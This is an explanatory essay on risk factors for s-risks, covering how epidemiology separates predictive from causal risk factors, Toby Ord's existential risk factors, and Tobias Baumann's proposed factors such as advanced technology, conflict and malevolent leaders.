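# Risk factors for very bad outcomes: what they are, how to identify reliable ones, and when they support robust interventions

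## Very bad outcomes and the problem of too many scenarios

A risk factor is a condition that makes a bad outcome more likely or more severe without being that outcome itself. Smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer, and weak government is a risk factor for harm from earthquakes because it hampers rescue. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2019) applied the concept to futures with vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Nobody has observed such a future or can list all the ways one might come about. Baumann proposed looking for conditions that would make many of these futures more likely or worse, in the hope that addressing those conditions would help regardless of which future turned out to be the real danger.

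### What an s-risk is

An s-risk (the "s" is for suffering) is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The term goes back to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik, according to David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). (The Center is a research organisation that works mainly on s-risks.)

Factory farming gives some sense of the scale. The meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. But *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has come true, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Suffering on that scale would probably require either settling space or cheaply mass-producing artificial minds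 that can suffer. Philosophers dispute whether artificial minds could suffer at all.

Definitions of very bad outcomes differ. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Simon Knutsson, 2025) quotes a definition from Baumann's 2022 book, which covers scenarios with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor instead count suffering that is large relative to the future suffering people can expect and influence, so a mostly happy future can qualify. Their example has 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones.

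Mat Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, finds Baumann's threshold too restrictive and would count any possible future with substantial suffering. He also objects that a galaxy full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of mild discomfort, would qualify because the discomfort adds up to an astronomical total. The word "severe" in the sentence Knutsson quotes seems to exclude that case. The threshold is harder to settle, but the case for studying risk factors does not depend on it, because a condition that makes futures worse does so whether or not they meet the threshold.

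Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism into three types. An incidental s-risk is a by-product. Somebody is after something else, and the efficient way to get it causes vast suffering that they do not care enough to avoid. They might, for instance, run huge numbers of detailed simulations for the information, with minds inside them that can suffer. An agential s-risk involves intent, as when a sadistic dictator gets hold of technology far more powerful than any the dictators of the twentieth century had. A natural s-risk needs no agent at all. Wild animals on Earth go hungry and fall ill without anyone's having arranged it, and the same could be true on a great many planets. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks, partly because nobody has observed life elsewhere. (If humans carried wildlife to other planets themselves, he would call the result incidental.)

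The mechanisms have little in common, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent another. For example, a cheap, painless substitute for a cruel production process could remove an incidental s-risk, but it would not stop a sadist from causing suffering deliberately.

### Why the scenarios do not add up

A scenario is one specific course of events that ends in a very bad outcome. Max Daniel's 2017 talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, opens with one from the television series *Black Mirror*. A salesman sells copies of human minds as virtual assistants. When one copy refuses to serve, he speeds up time for her so that she goes through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Daniel argued that any particular scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as described, but that the range of scenarios as bad or worse is broad.

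The severity of an outcome is how much suffering it contains if it happens. It combines two things that Daniel, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, keeps apart: how many beings the outcome affects, and how bad it is for each of them. Expected severity is then the probability of each outcome times its severity, summed over outcomes:

E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is a probability, s a severity, and n the number of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that probability times severity has become the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, largely because of a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. On this measure, an intervention against s-risks is good to the extent that it lowers E.

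In principle, one could score an intervention by tracing its effect on every term. Take three scenarios with made-up numbers. Scenario A has a probability of 1% and a severity of 10 units, B has 0.5% and 100 units, and C has 0.1% and 1,000 units. They contribute 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, so E is 1.6. An intervention that halves the probability of A lowers E by 0.05. If it also raises the probability of C from 0.1% to 0.11%, it adds 0.1 and does harm on balance. Now suppose everyone has overlooked a scenario D, with a probability of 0.2% and a severity of 1,000 units. D contributes 2.0, more than A, B and C together, and the intervention's effect on D could far outweigh all the effects that were calculated.

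An intervention may well reduce one risk while increasing another, which a planner who considers only the first risk would miss. Disaster shelters, for example, make humanity more likely to survive a catastrophe. In a 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor suggest that shelters may also make the future worse on average, if the survivors rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races than the world has now.

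The real list of s-risk scenarios is much harder to work with than A to D, partly because it is long. Baumann (2017) calls s-risks "disjunctive", meaning that they can come about in many unrelated ways. Small probabilities add up across many scenarios. If a hundred independent scenarios each had a one in a thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%. Althaus and Gloor add that people are bad at estimating such combined probabilities. They cite an experimental finding, the disjunction fallacy, that people sometimes rate "one of these will happen" as less likely than a single item on the list.

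That is a fair warning against dismissing s-risks because each story sounds far-fetched, but it is not an estimate of their probability. The hundred scenarios might be variants of five, and each might have a chance of one in a billion. Two sources give estimates, though neither bases them on counting anything. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, guesses in its profile *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself, but says it does not know. According to Rozas, Baumann's book puts the probability of s-risks at no less than one in a thousand.

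Better probability estimates are also unlikely. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a guess about how often a new type of machine part will fail needs constant revision. That guess can be corrected by counting failures, but guesses about s-risks cannot be corrected in this way. Baumann notes the lack of clear feedback loops, especially for scenarios with no historical precedent, and concludes that the usual evidence-based methods do not straightforwardly apply.

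Perhaps the most serious problem is that the list of scenarios has gaps, which more work on the known scenarios does not fill. Baumann notes that scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and he warns that his own examples might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. He also worries about availability bias, the tendency to treat whatever comes easily to mind as typical. On this view, a detailed scenario can make a planner's judgement worse. The fact that the salesman and his captive assistant are easy to picture is no evidence that virtual assistants are the main source of danger.

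Philosophers call the general predicament cluelessness. An action's effects on the far future may depend so heavily on unknown things that nobody can tell whether the action does good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes two ways of making the problem smaller. The first is to concentrate on events in the near future that would lock the world into a bad state for a very long time. The second is to put later generations in a better position to act, since they will know more about the dangers they face. Both still require a judgement about general features of a society, such as which lasting states are more prone to s-risks or what would help later people prevent them, and a list of scenarios does not provide that judgement.

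### From scenarios to conditions

Because we currently have no good answer to which scenario will happen, Baumann instead asks which conditions make many scenarios worse. We may be able to answer that question even without a complete list of scenarios.

A condition that many scenarios share affects many terms of the sum at once. Suppose a condition raised the probability of every scenario by a tenth and left the severities unchanged. The sum, E, would also rise by a tenth, and we could know this without listing the scenarios or estimating their probabilities and severities. No real condition affects every scenario so evenly. The reasoning also covers scenarios that nobody has thought of only if they too depend on the condition, which is a guess. It may be a good guess, since most ways of causing suffering on a cosmic scale presumably need enormously powerful technology.

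When Baumann revised his proposal in 2022, he explained it with an example from health. A doctor can give a patient sound advice to walk more and eat better without knowing whether the patient was heading for a heart attack, diabetes or neither, because inactivity and a poor diet contribute to many diseases. A patient who waits for a diagnosis before acting has often waited too long. Similarly, the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the original post, *Risk factors for s-risks*, says that some s-risks may need action well in advance, since nobody can prevent the suffering by the time it happens.

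Engineers reason in much the same way about fire. They can remove the sources of ignition they know of, or they can replace flammable materials with ones that do not burn. The main reason to prefer replacing the materials is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a hazard that still exists can always meet a trigger that nobody foresaw. Risk factors for s-risks will seldom be as easy to remove as flammable materials, but the same reasoning applies.

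Some earlier work in risk governance also looked at shared conditions rather than single events. In *The Emergence of Risks*, a report for the International Risk Governance Council, Graham, Fineberg and Helbing (2010) describe a common "fertile ground" from which new risks grow in many fields. To help practitioners anticipate risks, they identify twelve generic factors that contribute to it.

Baumann made the proposal for s-risks in a post published on 13 February 2019. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy, he credits a comment by Max Daniel on the concept of risk factors as the inspiration. At that stage, he modelled the idea on disaster prevention. He wrote that inadequate governance causes no specific disaster but may hinder an effective response to one, and so increase the damage. He named four factors for s-risks, including advanced technology and polarised values, and guessed that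 they do more harm in combination than their separate effects would suggest.

The 2022 revision uses medicine as its model instead. It is also a chapter of *Avoiding the Worst*, the book Baumann wrote that year partly because no single comprehensive introduction to s-risks existed. The chapter opens the part on how to reduce s-risks, ahead of the chapters on moral advocacy, politics and emerging technologies. This placement reflects the purpose of risk factors, which is to guide the choice of what to do.

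The medical model is hard to apply to s-risks. Doctors can call inactivity a risk factor because researchers have followed large numbers of people for years and counted who fell ill. Disaster planners have records of past earthquakes and floods. Nobody has a record of s-risks, so it is unclear how anyone could recognise a reliable risk factor for one. Even if someone did, acting on it might not work, because a condition can accompany bad outcomes without causing them. A condition that does cause them may be impossible to change, or changing it may do other damage.

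## What makes something a risk factor

For decades, some people used "risk factor" to mean a condition that predicts a bad outcome, while others used it to mean a condition that causes one. The difference matters for s-risks because changing something that only predicts an outcome may not prevent it.

### A phrase that nobody defined

*If the Framingham Heart Study Did Not Invent the Risk Factor* (Jones and Oppenheimer, 2017) reports a search of digitised journals, books and newspapers, which found that the term "risk factor" is much older than most historians say. They credit it to the Framingham Heart Study, an American project that began in 1947 and followed people for years to see who developed heart disease. Its researchers published a paper in 1961 with "factors of risk" in the title and "risk factors" in the text.

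Jones and Oppenheimer's earliest example is from 1895, when the *New York Times* reported that a meeting of insurers had discussed "the bicycle as a risk factor in accident insurance". They point out that this could mean two things. It could mean that cycling makes injuries more likely, which is how an epidemiologist would understand it today, or that the risk is itself the factor, one of several things an insurer must consider when setting a price.

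Both meanings stayed in use. In 1922, *The Lancet* listed propeller accidents among the "risk factors" for injury in the Royal Air Force, meaning things that made injury more likely. In July 1961, the same month as the Framingham paper, a newspaper wrote that American space flights had a 90 per cent safety factor and "a ten per cent risk factor", meaning the probability of disaster.

The Framingham researchers used the term "risk factor" without defining it. Their lead author, William Kannel, later said he had forgotten coining it until someone reminded him. The term caught on more slowly than historians had assumed, and remained rare in the titles of medical papers until the mid-1970s.

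### Four questions about caviar

In *Is caviar a risk factor for being a millionaire?*, Huitfeldt (2016) argues that medical researchers still use "risk factor" in four senses, one for each kind of question they ask. He illustrates these senses with an imaginary investigator who wants to know how caviar relates to wealth.

The investigator begins with diagnosis, which here means working out whether a secretive friend is already a millionaire. People who eat caviar are more likely to be millionaires, so seeing the friend order it is evidence that he is rich. Prognosis means predicting whether someone will become a millionaire later. Eating caviar doesn't help predict this in the imaginary study, because some caviar eaters are about to inherit a fortune, others are about to go broke, and the two groups cancel out.

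Next, the investigator wants to get rich himself, so he asks about the treatment effect, which is how eating caviar changes a person's chances of becoming a millionaire. He randomly assigns half of a large group of non-millionaires to spend most of their income on caviar, and they tend to go bankrupt. Finally, he asks about aetiology, which is the role caviar played in making actual millionaires rich. He never finds out, because the available methods require strong and often unrealistic assumptions.

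So eating caviar is a good sign that someone is wealthy now, but it doesn't predict future wealth or make people rich. Two scientists who use "risk factor" in different senses could disagree about whether caviar is one and both be right, and no study could settle their dispute.

For some variables, all four answers agree. Huitfeldt says that cholesterol is believed to be a risk factor for heart disease in every sense. But the answers can also conflict. If a patient has had a coronary bypass, a doctor should raise her estimate of the patient's risk, because surgeons perform bypasses on people who already have heart disease. Yet the operation itself almost certainly lowered the patient's risk, so it would be a mistake to treat this predictor as a cause and conclude that surgeons should stop performing bypasses.

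Huitfeldt wants journal editors to ban the term "risk factor" and make researchers say which relation they mean. He also considers reserving the term for causes, as Miquel Porta's *Dictionary of Epidemiology* does. But that would work only if everyone complied, and it would imply that researchers care only about causes, when better predictions are valuable too.

He is right about the ambiguity, but a ban seems unnecessary if writers add a word to say whether a factor predicts the outcome or causes it. The treatment effect is the sense that matters most for Baumann's purpose, because he wants to know how the risk of vast suffering would change if people changed a condition. He can't learn that just from how well the condition predicts the risk.

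### A ladder of evidence

Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) kept the term and set conditions for using it. Their scheme works like a ladder, on which a variable climbs as the evidence about it improves:

- A correlate is a variable that is somehow associated with the outcome.
- A risk factor is a correlate that researchers have shown to come before the outcome.
- A fixed marker is a risk factor that cannot change, such as a person's year of birth.
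- A variable marker is a risk factor that can change, but nobody has shown that changing it changes the outcome.
- A causal risk factor is one that researchers have changed, and have shown to change the outcome as a result.

A risk factor must come before the outcome, which rules out many candidates. Suppose a survey finds that people with depression sleep badly. The insomnia could have contributed to the depression, or the depression could be keeping them awake. *Epidemiological Methods* (Kraemer, 2009) explains that researchers usually cannot distinguish a risk factor from a symptom or a result of the illness using a survey taken at a single moment. Fixed markers are an exception because they are present from birth. They help doctors find the people most in danger, but nobody can change them, so they are of little use for designing ways to prevent the illness.

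Kraemer also shows that whether a trait counts as a risk factor can depend on how long researchers follow people. In her hypothetical example, 30% of people with a certain trait eventually fall ill, most of them early. Among people without the trait, 50% fall ill, but later. After about 18 years, a larger share of the second group has fallen ill. Researchers would therefore call the trait a risk factor after a ten-year study, but a protective factor, meaning one that lowers the risk, after a lifelong study. Similarly, a condition that raises s-risks over the next fifty years might lower them over the next thousand, so a claim about a risk factor should specify a time horizon.

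With enough participants, a study can detect an association too small to be worth acting on. Kraemer gives the example of treating 500 people to prevent one case of coronary disease, which might be worth it if the treatment is half a baby aspirin a day but not if it is risky surgery.

Kraemer and colleagues base every definition on documented evidence and not on hypotheses, which makes their scheme awkward to apply to s-risks. There is no record of s-risks to study, so candidates cannot meet even the scheme's lowest level, and by that standard there are no risk factors for s-risks. Baumann offers hypotheses about which conditions would turn out to be causal risk factors if anyone could check. Calling these conditions "factors" should not suggest that they are as well established as smoking is in medicine.

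Kazdin, Kraemer and Kessler (1997) describe the rungs as levels of understanding, which seems right, since smoking caused lung cancer before any researcher had shown that it did. It therefore helps to have a second definition based on what is true of a condition, regardless of what anyone has shown.

### Seeing a factor and setting it

Let S be the severity of the outcome, with S = 0 if nothing bad happens, and let E(S) be the expected severity. Let F be the condition in question, and suppose for simplicity that it can only be high or low.

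F predicts the outcome if

E(S | F = high) > E(S | F = low)

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the severity we should expect if we learn that F is high, and the right side is the severity we should expect if we learn that F is low. In both cases we have only observed F, without intervening to change it.

F is a causal risk factor if

E(S | do(F = high)) > E(S | do(F = low))

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that somebody sets F to the given level from outside, whatever it would otherwise have been, and everything else changes only if it depends on F. If the inequality runs the other way, F is a protective factor. A marker is a variable that meets the condition for predicting but may not meet the one for causing.

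Yellow fingers can predict lung cancer without causing it, because smoking causes both. *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) uses this example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 people smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. Suppose also that 150 of the smokers and none of the non-smokers have yellow fingers.

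Of the 150 people with yellow fingers, 15 get lung cancer, which is 10%. The other 850 people are 50 smokers, with 5 cases, and 800 non-smokers, with 8 cases, so 13 of them get lung cancer, or about 1.5%. Yellow fingers are therefore a strong predictor of lung cancer. But if everybody scrubbed their fingers clean, setting F to low, there would still be 28 cases in total, because the same 200 people would still smoke.

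Intervening on F means setting F. If expected severity is the same whether F is set high or low, changing F won't reduce it, however well F predicts severity. So to decide what to change, we need to know which factors are risk factors in the causal sense.

Political conditions raise the same problem. If people tend to emigrate in large numbers from countries that are about to become tyrannies, mass emigration would be a useful warning sign. But closing the border to reduce emigration would not make tyranny less likely, and it would trap people trying to escape.

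Medicine has made expensive mistakes of this kind. Schooling and Jones describe the case of high-density lipoprotein cholesterol, which predicts heart disease well enough that researchers long assumed it was worth changing. After more than 35 years of investment, and the failure of an entire new class of drugs, researchers recently concluded that it is not a cause. (How they tell causes from predictors is a large subject of its own.)

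A predictor can be useful even if it is not a cause. For example, doctors can estimate a healthy person's ten-year risk of heart disease with a score developed at Framingham, which combines age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, blood fats and diabetes. They do not need to know whether each item is a cause, because they use the score only to decide who should be offered a treatment that already works. Similarly, people could use a reliable marker for s-risks to decide when or where to act, provided they had some other reason to think the action would help.

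The opposite mistake is to overlook a cause because it does not predict anything. If everybody smoked equally, comparing people would not reveal that smoking causes lung cancer, because smoking could not explain why some people got it and others did not. Schooling and Jones note that researchers rarely identify causes that are present everywhere in a community. This is a worry for s-risks because we have only one human history to learn from, and comparing the societies in it would not reveal a condition they all shared, however much that condition contributed to the danger.

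The formal definition does not require that anyone be able to change F, or that changing it be worthwhile. It also does not specify how to set F, and two methods that lower F by the same amount may have very different side effects.

### Probability and severity

A factor can raise expected severity by making an outcome more likely or by making it more severe if it occurs. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an outcome with a severity of 100 units, so the expected severity is 1. A factor that doubles either the probability or the severity raises expected severity to 2, and a factor that doubles both raises it to 4.

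The two effects multiply, so each doubling alone adds 1 unit, but both together add 3. A condition that makes a catastrophe both more likely and harder to contain is therefore worse than the sum of its separate effects.

Weak government in an earthquake zone raises risk almost entirely by making disasters more severe, so we would miss it if we looked only for things that trigger disasters. Similarly, for s-risks, something that makes vast suffering harder to stop once it has begun can matter as much as something that helps it begin.

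A factor can also make a bad outcome more likely but less severe. Foresters sometimes burn undergrowth deliberately, which means more fires but smaller ones. If a factor doubles the probability of a bad outcome and cuts its severity to a quarter, expected severity halves. If the aim is to reduce suffering, I think such a factor is clearly protective, even though a loose definition would count it as a risk factor because it raises the probability.

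### Ord's existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord developed a closely related concept in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about existential risks, which are threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. The reference entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites the book, defines an existential risk factor as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. An existential security factor decreases that probability, so epidemiologists would call it a protective factor.

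These definitions mention only probability, which makes sense if one treats all existential catastrophes as roughly equally bad. For s-risks, leaving out severity would be a serious omission, because one s-risk could involve thousands of times as much suffering as another.

Ord's main contribution is a way of measuring how much a factor matters. He explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Imagine a button that would guarantee that the great powers do not go to war with one another this century. Estimate the total existential risk as things stand, estimate it again on the assumption that someone has pressed the button, and subtract:

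contribution of F = E(S) − E(S | do(F = none))

The button is a case of setting a factor from outside, though Ord does not use this notation. To get his measure, let S be 1 if an existential catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, so that expected severity is the probability of existential catastrophe.

Ord guesses that pressing the button would remove about a tenth of the total risk. He puts the total at about one in six for the century, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. He thinks this is far more than asteroids contribute, even though an asteroid could wipe out humanity directly and a war would mostly add to the risk indirectly, by encouraging weapons programmes and preventing cooperation. On this view, work on relations between China and America may do more to reduce existential risk than tracking asteroids does.

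These figures are guesses. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat from the book that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability. The method makes factors comparable with direct risks by putting both on one scale, and somebody with different estimates could use it just as well.

The contributions of different factors need not add up to the total. Suppose the total risk is 10%, and 4 of those 10 percentage points come from catastrophes that need both a war and a secret weapons programme. Preventing the war would remove 4 points, and so would ending the programme. Doing both would still remove only 4, because either one alone prevents all of these catastrophes. Ord says in the interview that factors overlap in general.

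Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, observed that how much a factor contributes also depends on the size of the risks it affects. Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction this century at about one in 10,000, and the chance that an engineered pandemic does at one in 30. A factor that made the natural risk ten times greater would add 0.09 percentage points, while one that increased the engineered risk by only a tenth would add 0.33 points, more than three times as much.

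Schooling and Jones point out that even if we know how much disease would not have occurred without some exposure, removing the exposure now may not have the same effect. Similarly, a world that has just ended an arms race still has weapons that would not exist if the race had never happened.

Ord himself adds another caution, calling the whole idea "a dangerous observation". Almost anything that people already consider important, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little. Someone who wants to work on education anyway can therefore call it a security factor and stop looking for anything better. Even if a factor has a large effect on risk, so many things may influence it that one person's work hardly changes it. Ord still thinks the concept is worth having, because without it people who care about existential risk tend to dismiss everything outside a short list of direct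 threats.

In a later update to the book, Ord uses climate change to distinguish two ways our estimate of a risk can fall. Humanity's efforts have lowered the risk itself by reducing emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found evidence that temperatures will respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, which is good news, but finding it did not make the world safer. This is again the difference between setting a risk and seeing it, and we can't tell which happened from a lower probability alone.

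### Risks, hazards and other neighbours

Several other terms are easy to confuse with "risk factor", and a case from Wiblin and colleagues' notes to the interview helps to separate some of them. In 2007, the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe and started an outbreak. The facility made repairs and got its licence back, and two weeks later it had another leak.

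The risk was the possibility of an outbreak. The pipe's poor repair was a risk factor because it made an outbreak more likely but was not itself an outbreak. A simple test is whether the bad outcome has begun once the condition is present. The outbreak had not begun when the pipe was merely in poor repair. By the same test, a regime that is already inflicting astronomical suffering is not a risk factor for an s-risk, because the s-risk has happened. The newspaper that gave space flight a "ten per cent risk factor" was using the term for the risk itself.

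A hazard is the thing that does the damage. Here it was the virus, since a pipe leaking clean water would have harmed no animals. Exposure is whatever the hazard can reach, such as the livestock on nearby farms. (Epidemiologists also use "exposure" more broadly, for almost any candidate cause.) Vulnerability is how badly those animals fare if the virus reaches them. Either exposure or vulnerability can be high when the other is low. For example, a vaccinated herd next to the facility would be exposed but not very vulnerable.

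These categories overlap with risk factors. More livestock nearby or fewer vaccinations would make an outbreak worse, so greater exposure and greater vulnerability are both risk factors under the formal definition. The presence of the virus, which is the hazard, is also a risk factor because removing it would lower expected severity. The three categories describe the part something plays in a disaster, while "risk factor" describes only its effect on expected severity.

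Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that the study of existential risk should look beyond hazards. They note that some sources of risk lie in human nature or in our location in space and time. Others result from inaction or badly designed action, and people created some on purpose. They think paying attention to these differences reveals a wider range of policies. The advice seems even more apt for s-risks, where the hazards are mostly unknown but we can still ask how many beings might be exposed to the suffering and how well they could protect themselves.

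A necessary condition is one without which the outcome cannot happen, as HIV infection is for AIDS. Unprotected sex is a risk factor for AIDS but not a necessary condition, because people also contract the virus through shared needles or blood transfusions, or from their mothers at birth. Some necessary conditions are poor targets for intervention. Suffering requires beings who can suffer, but hardly anyone would accept removing all such beings to prevent s-risks.

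A sufficient cause guarantees the outcome. Great-power war is not a sufficient cause of existential catastrophe, since humanity has survived two world wars. Epidemiologists generally think of a risk factor as one of a set of conditions that are sufficient only together. On this view, many smokers never get lung cancer because some of the other conditions are missing.

A single counterexample can refute a claim that something is necessary or sufficient for an outcome, but not a claim that it is a risk factor. Smoking is a risk factor for early death even though some smokers live to 95. Similarly, if Baumann is right that polarised values are a risk factor for s-risks, we should still expect some polarised societies to avoid terrible outcomes and some harmonious ones to produce them.

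## The risk factors proposed for s-risks

Baumann has proposed two lists of risk factors for s-risks, each with four entries, one in the original 2019 post and one in the 2022 revision.

| 2019 | 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced technological capabilities | Advanced technology and space colonisation | Space colonisation, the main example in 2019, is now in the heading |
| Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks | Lack of adequate prevention | Only the wording |
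| Inadequate security and law enforcement | Conflict and hostility | No longer a separate factor |
| Polarisation and divergence of values | Conflict and hostility | Now covers weak security too |
| No separate entry | Malevolent actors | New |

The 2019 list mentioned malevolent people twice, as the reason a society needs good security and as one result of diverging values. In 2020, Baumann and David Althaus wrote a long essay about such people gaining power, which probably explains why they have their own entry in the 2022 list.

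Baumann supports each factor by explaining how it would work.

### Technology and space

The simplest factor is the ability to cause astronomical suffering, which humanity does not yet have. If space travel became cheap enough, people would probably spread to other planets. The number of beings who can suffer would then multiply, and the amount of suffering could multiply with it. If humanity never leaves Earth, the limit on how bad things can get is much lower. Space colonisation therefore mainly increases the potential severity of s-risks.

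Technology can also make s-risks more likely. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few black ones, which represent technologies that make mass destruction easy. Baumann adds that some inventions might make it easy to create vast suffering, or give somebody a new reason to create it. Detailed simulations could do both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide describes a hypothetical civilisation that simulates the evolution of many forms of life to predict how other civilisations would behave. The civilisation would have a motive not to spare the simulated organisms from suffering, because doing so would take extra work and make the simulation less accurate.

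These mechanisms apply to incidental and agential s-risks. Natural s-risks need no technology, and advanced technology might even let people help animals on other planets. Baumann says that technology raises the stakes, not that it is bad in itself.

He also thinks the order of inventions matters less for s-risks than for extinction, because s-risks depend on what happens once a civilisation has invented everything it can. This conclusion seems premature, because if one group gained permanent control before that point, the order of inventions could determine which group it was.

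### Lack of prevention

Baumann thinks people could avert most s-risks, at least in principle, if they had the will to do so. He gives three reasons why they might not make the effort.

One risk factor is that people may be unaware of the danger. Humanity tends to deal with problems as they arise, which is too late for any s-risk that needs action well in advance. For instance, the designers of a powerful AI system might need to install safeguards before the system is in charge of anything important. One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal, which gives the system an additional, trivial goal so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of threatening to make people suffer. Unawareness could make any type of s-risk more probable.

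Another reason is competitive pressure. Suppose two developers would each like to spend another year on safety tests, but whoever waits will lose the market. Both may skip the tests, even if they understand the danger, because neither can hold the other to an agreement. Skipped tests could lead to incidental s-risks. A race can also turn into open conflict, in which one side might deliberately cause suffering to pressure the other.

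The last reason is indifference. Powerful people may know about an s-risk and be able to stop it, but not care enough to do so. They may have a narrow moral circle, giving moral weight to only some of the beings their actions affect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide compares this to slavery. Punishments aside, slaveholders generally did not aim to cause suffering, but they allowed it because they gave the victims no moral consideration. Future societies might treat digital minds the same way if they needed huge numbers of them for computational work.

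The harm done by indifference would depend partly on engineering. If designers could easily build useful minds that did not suffer, even slight concern would be enough to make them do it, but it would not be enough if such minds were much more expensive.

Indifference could also let natural s-risks continue, since people who do not care about animals on other planets will not help them. But people who do care might not intervene either, because they value undisturbed nature or fear making things worse. Baumann is unsure whether more concern would reduce agential s-risks, since compassion might increase them in some cases.

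### Conflict, hostility and weak security

Some people want to hurt others, and Baumann assumes that some still will in the future. Whether they can do so on a large scale depends on whether anyone can stop them. In the worst case, the rule of law breaks down completely. Even with working institutions, the police may be unable to detect or stop someone in time, and nobody yet knows how to police large numbers of autonomous AI agents. Weak law enforcement mainly affects agential s-risks, making them more likely, and also more severe if nobody can intervene once the suffering has started.

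Baumann thinks technology that favours the defender may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than weapons that favour the attacker. Military strategists often worry about the latter because they reward striking first. But if a ruler were safe from attack, outsiders would have no way to deter them, and the beings in the ruler's territory would have no protection from the ruler. Distance alone might make rulers this secure if different powers controlled different galaxies.

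*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and others, gives North Korea as a small present-day example. Its economy is tiny, but it can threaten enough damage to discourage other countries from intervening to stop its human rights abuses. The example shows that "security" can mean the security of a state or of the beings who live under it, and that increasing one can reduce the other.

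The other part of this factor is polarisation and divergence of values. Values diverge when people want different things, while polarisation adds hostility and a failure to understand the other side. Baumann notes that groups with very different values may still tolerate each other, so hostility is probably more harmful than the divergence itself.

He describes several ways it could do so. A powerful faction might override everyone else's concerns, including any concern about suffering. Hostile factions might also miss compromises that require little sacrifice. Suppose one faction runs an industry that uses artificial minds, and could remove 90% of their suffering by giving up 1% of its output. Another faction that cares about suffering might gladly compensate it for the lost output, but if the two refuse to negotiate, the suffering continues. In this case, hostility makes an incidental s-risk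 more severe. Hostility can also cause agential s-risks if a conflict escalates until one side carries out terrible threats. And the more widely values vary, the more likely somebody is to want to hurt others out of hatred, sadism or revenge.

Althaus gives a reason to expect conflicts over values to become more important. Many political disputes today are about practical matters such as how to create jobs. In a future with abundant wealth and no need for jobs, a larger share of disagreements could be about what is ultimately worth wanting, and these may be harder to settle.

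### Malevolent actors

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four traits. Psychologists call these the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a constant need for admiration.
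- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and mild versions are common. The traits tend to occur together, which makes them more dangerous. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out, people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen on power.

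Malevolent people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because they want power more than most people do and partly because their traits may help them get it. Althaus and Baumann think revolutions and other political instability make it easier for such people to gain power, whereas democracies plausibly select for more trustworthy leaders. They point out that if officials were chosen by lottery, malevolent people would be only as common among them as in the population. Fierce competition for office might make malevolent leaders more common than that, and good screening might make them less common.

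A malevolent leader could cause an s-risk in several ways. If advanced technology made a sadistic dictator's rule permanent, nobody could stop the suffering. Malevolent people also seem more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate. They tend to take more risks as well, so they might ignore warning signs in an AI project. This factor therefore mostly concerns agential s-risks, though recklessness could lead to incidental ones.

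The historical evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed signs of several of these traits, and all were directly involved in some of the greatest atrocities in history. But historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good. Political instability may also both bring malevolent people to power and lead directly to atrocities, in which case the two would occur together even if a leader's personality made no difference.

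Althaus and Baumann argue that personality does matter by pointing to leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose within rather autocratic systems but governed relatively well. The comparison is useful because the type of government is roughly similar, but a few hand-picked leaders cannot establish whether personality matters. They also cite a study finding that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Overall, they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wars, extremism and other broad dangers "fairly weak", and say they are only somewhat confident in the links.

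Psychologists may also be studying the wrong people, because much of the research on psychopathy uses prison inmates, who are often impulsive enough to get caught. A malevolent person with good self-control may never see a therapist or appear in court. The standard psychopathy checklist includes items on impulsiveness, but Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are probably cruel, manipulative and not impulsive at all.

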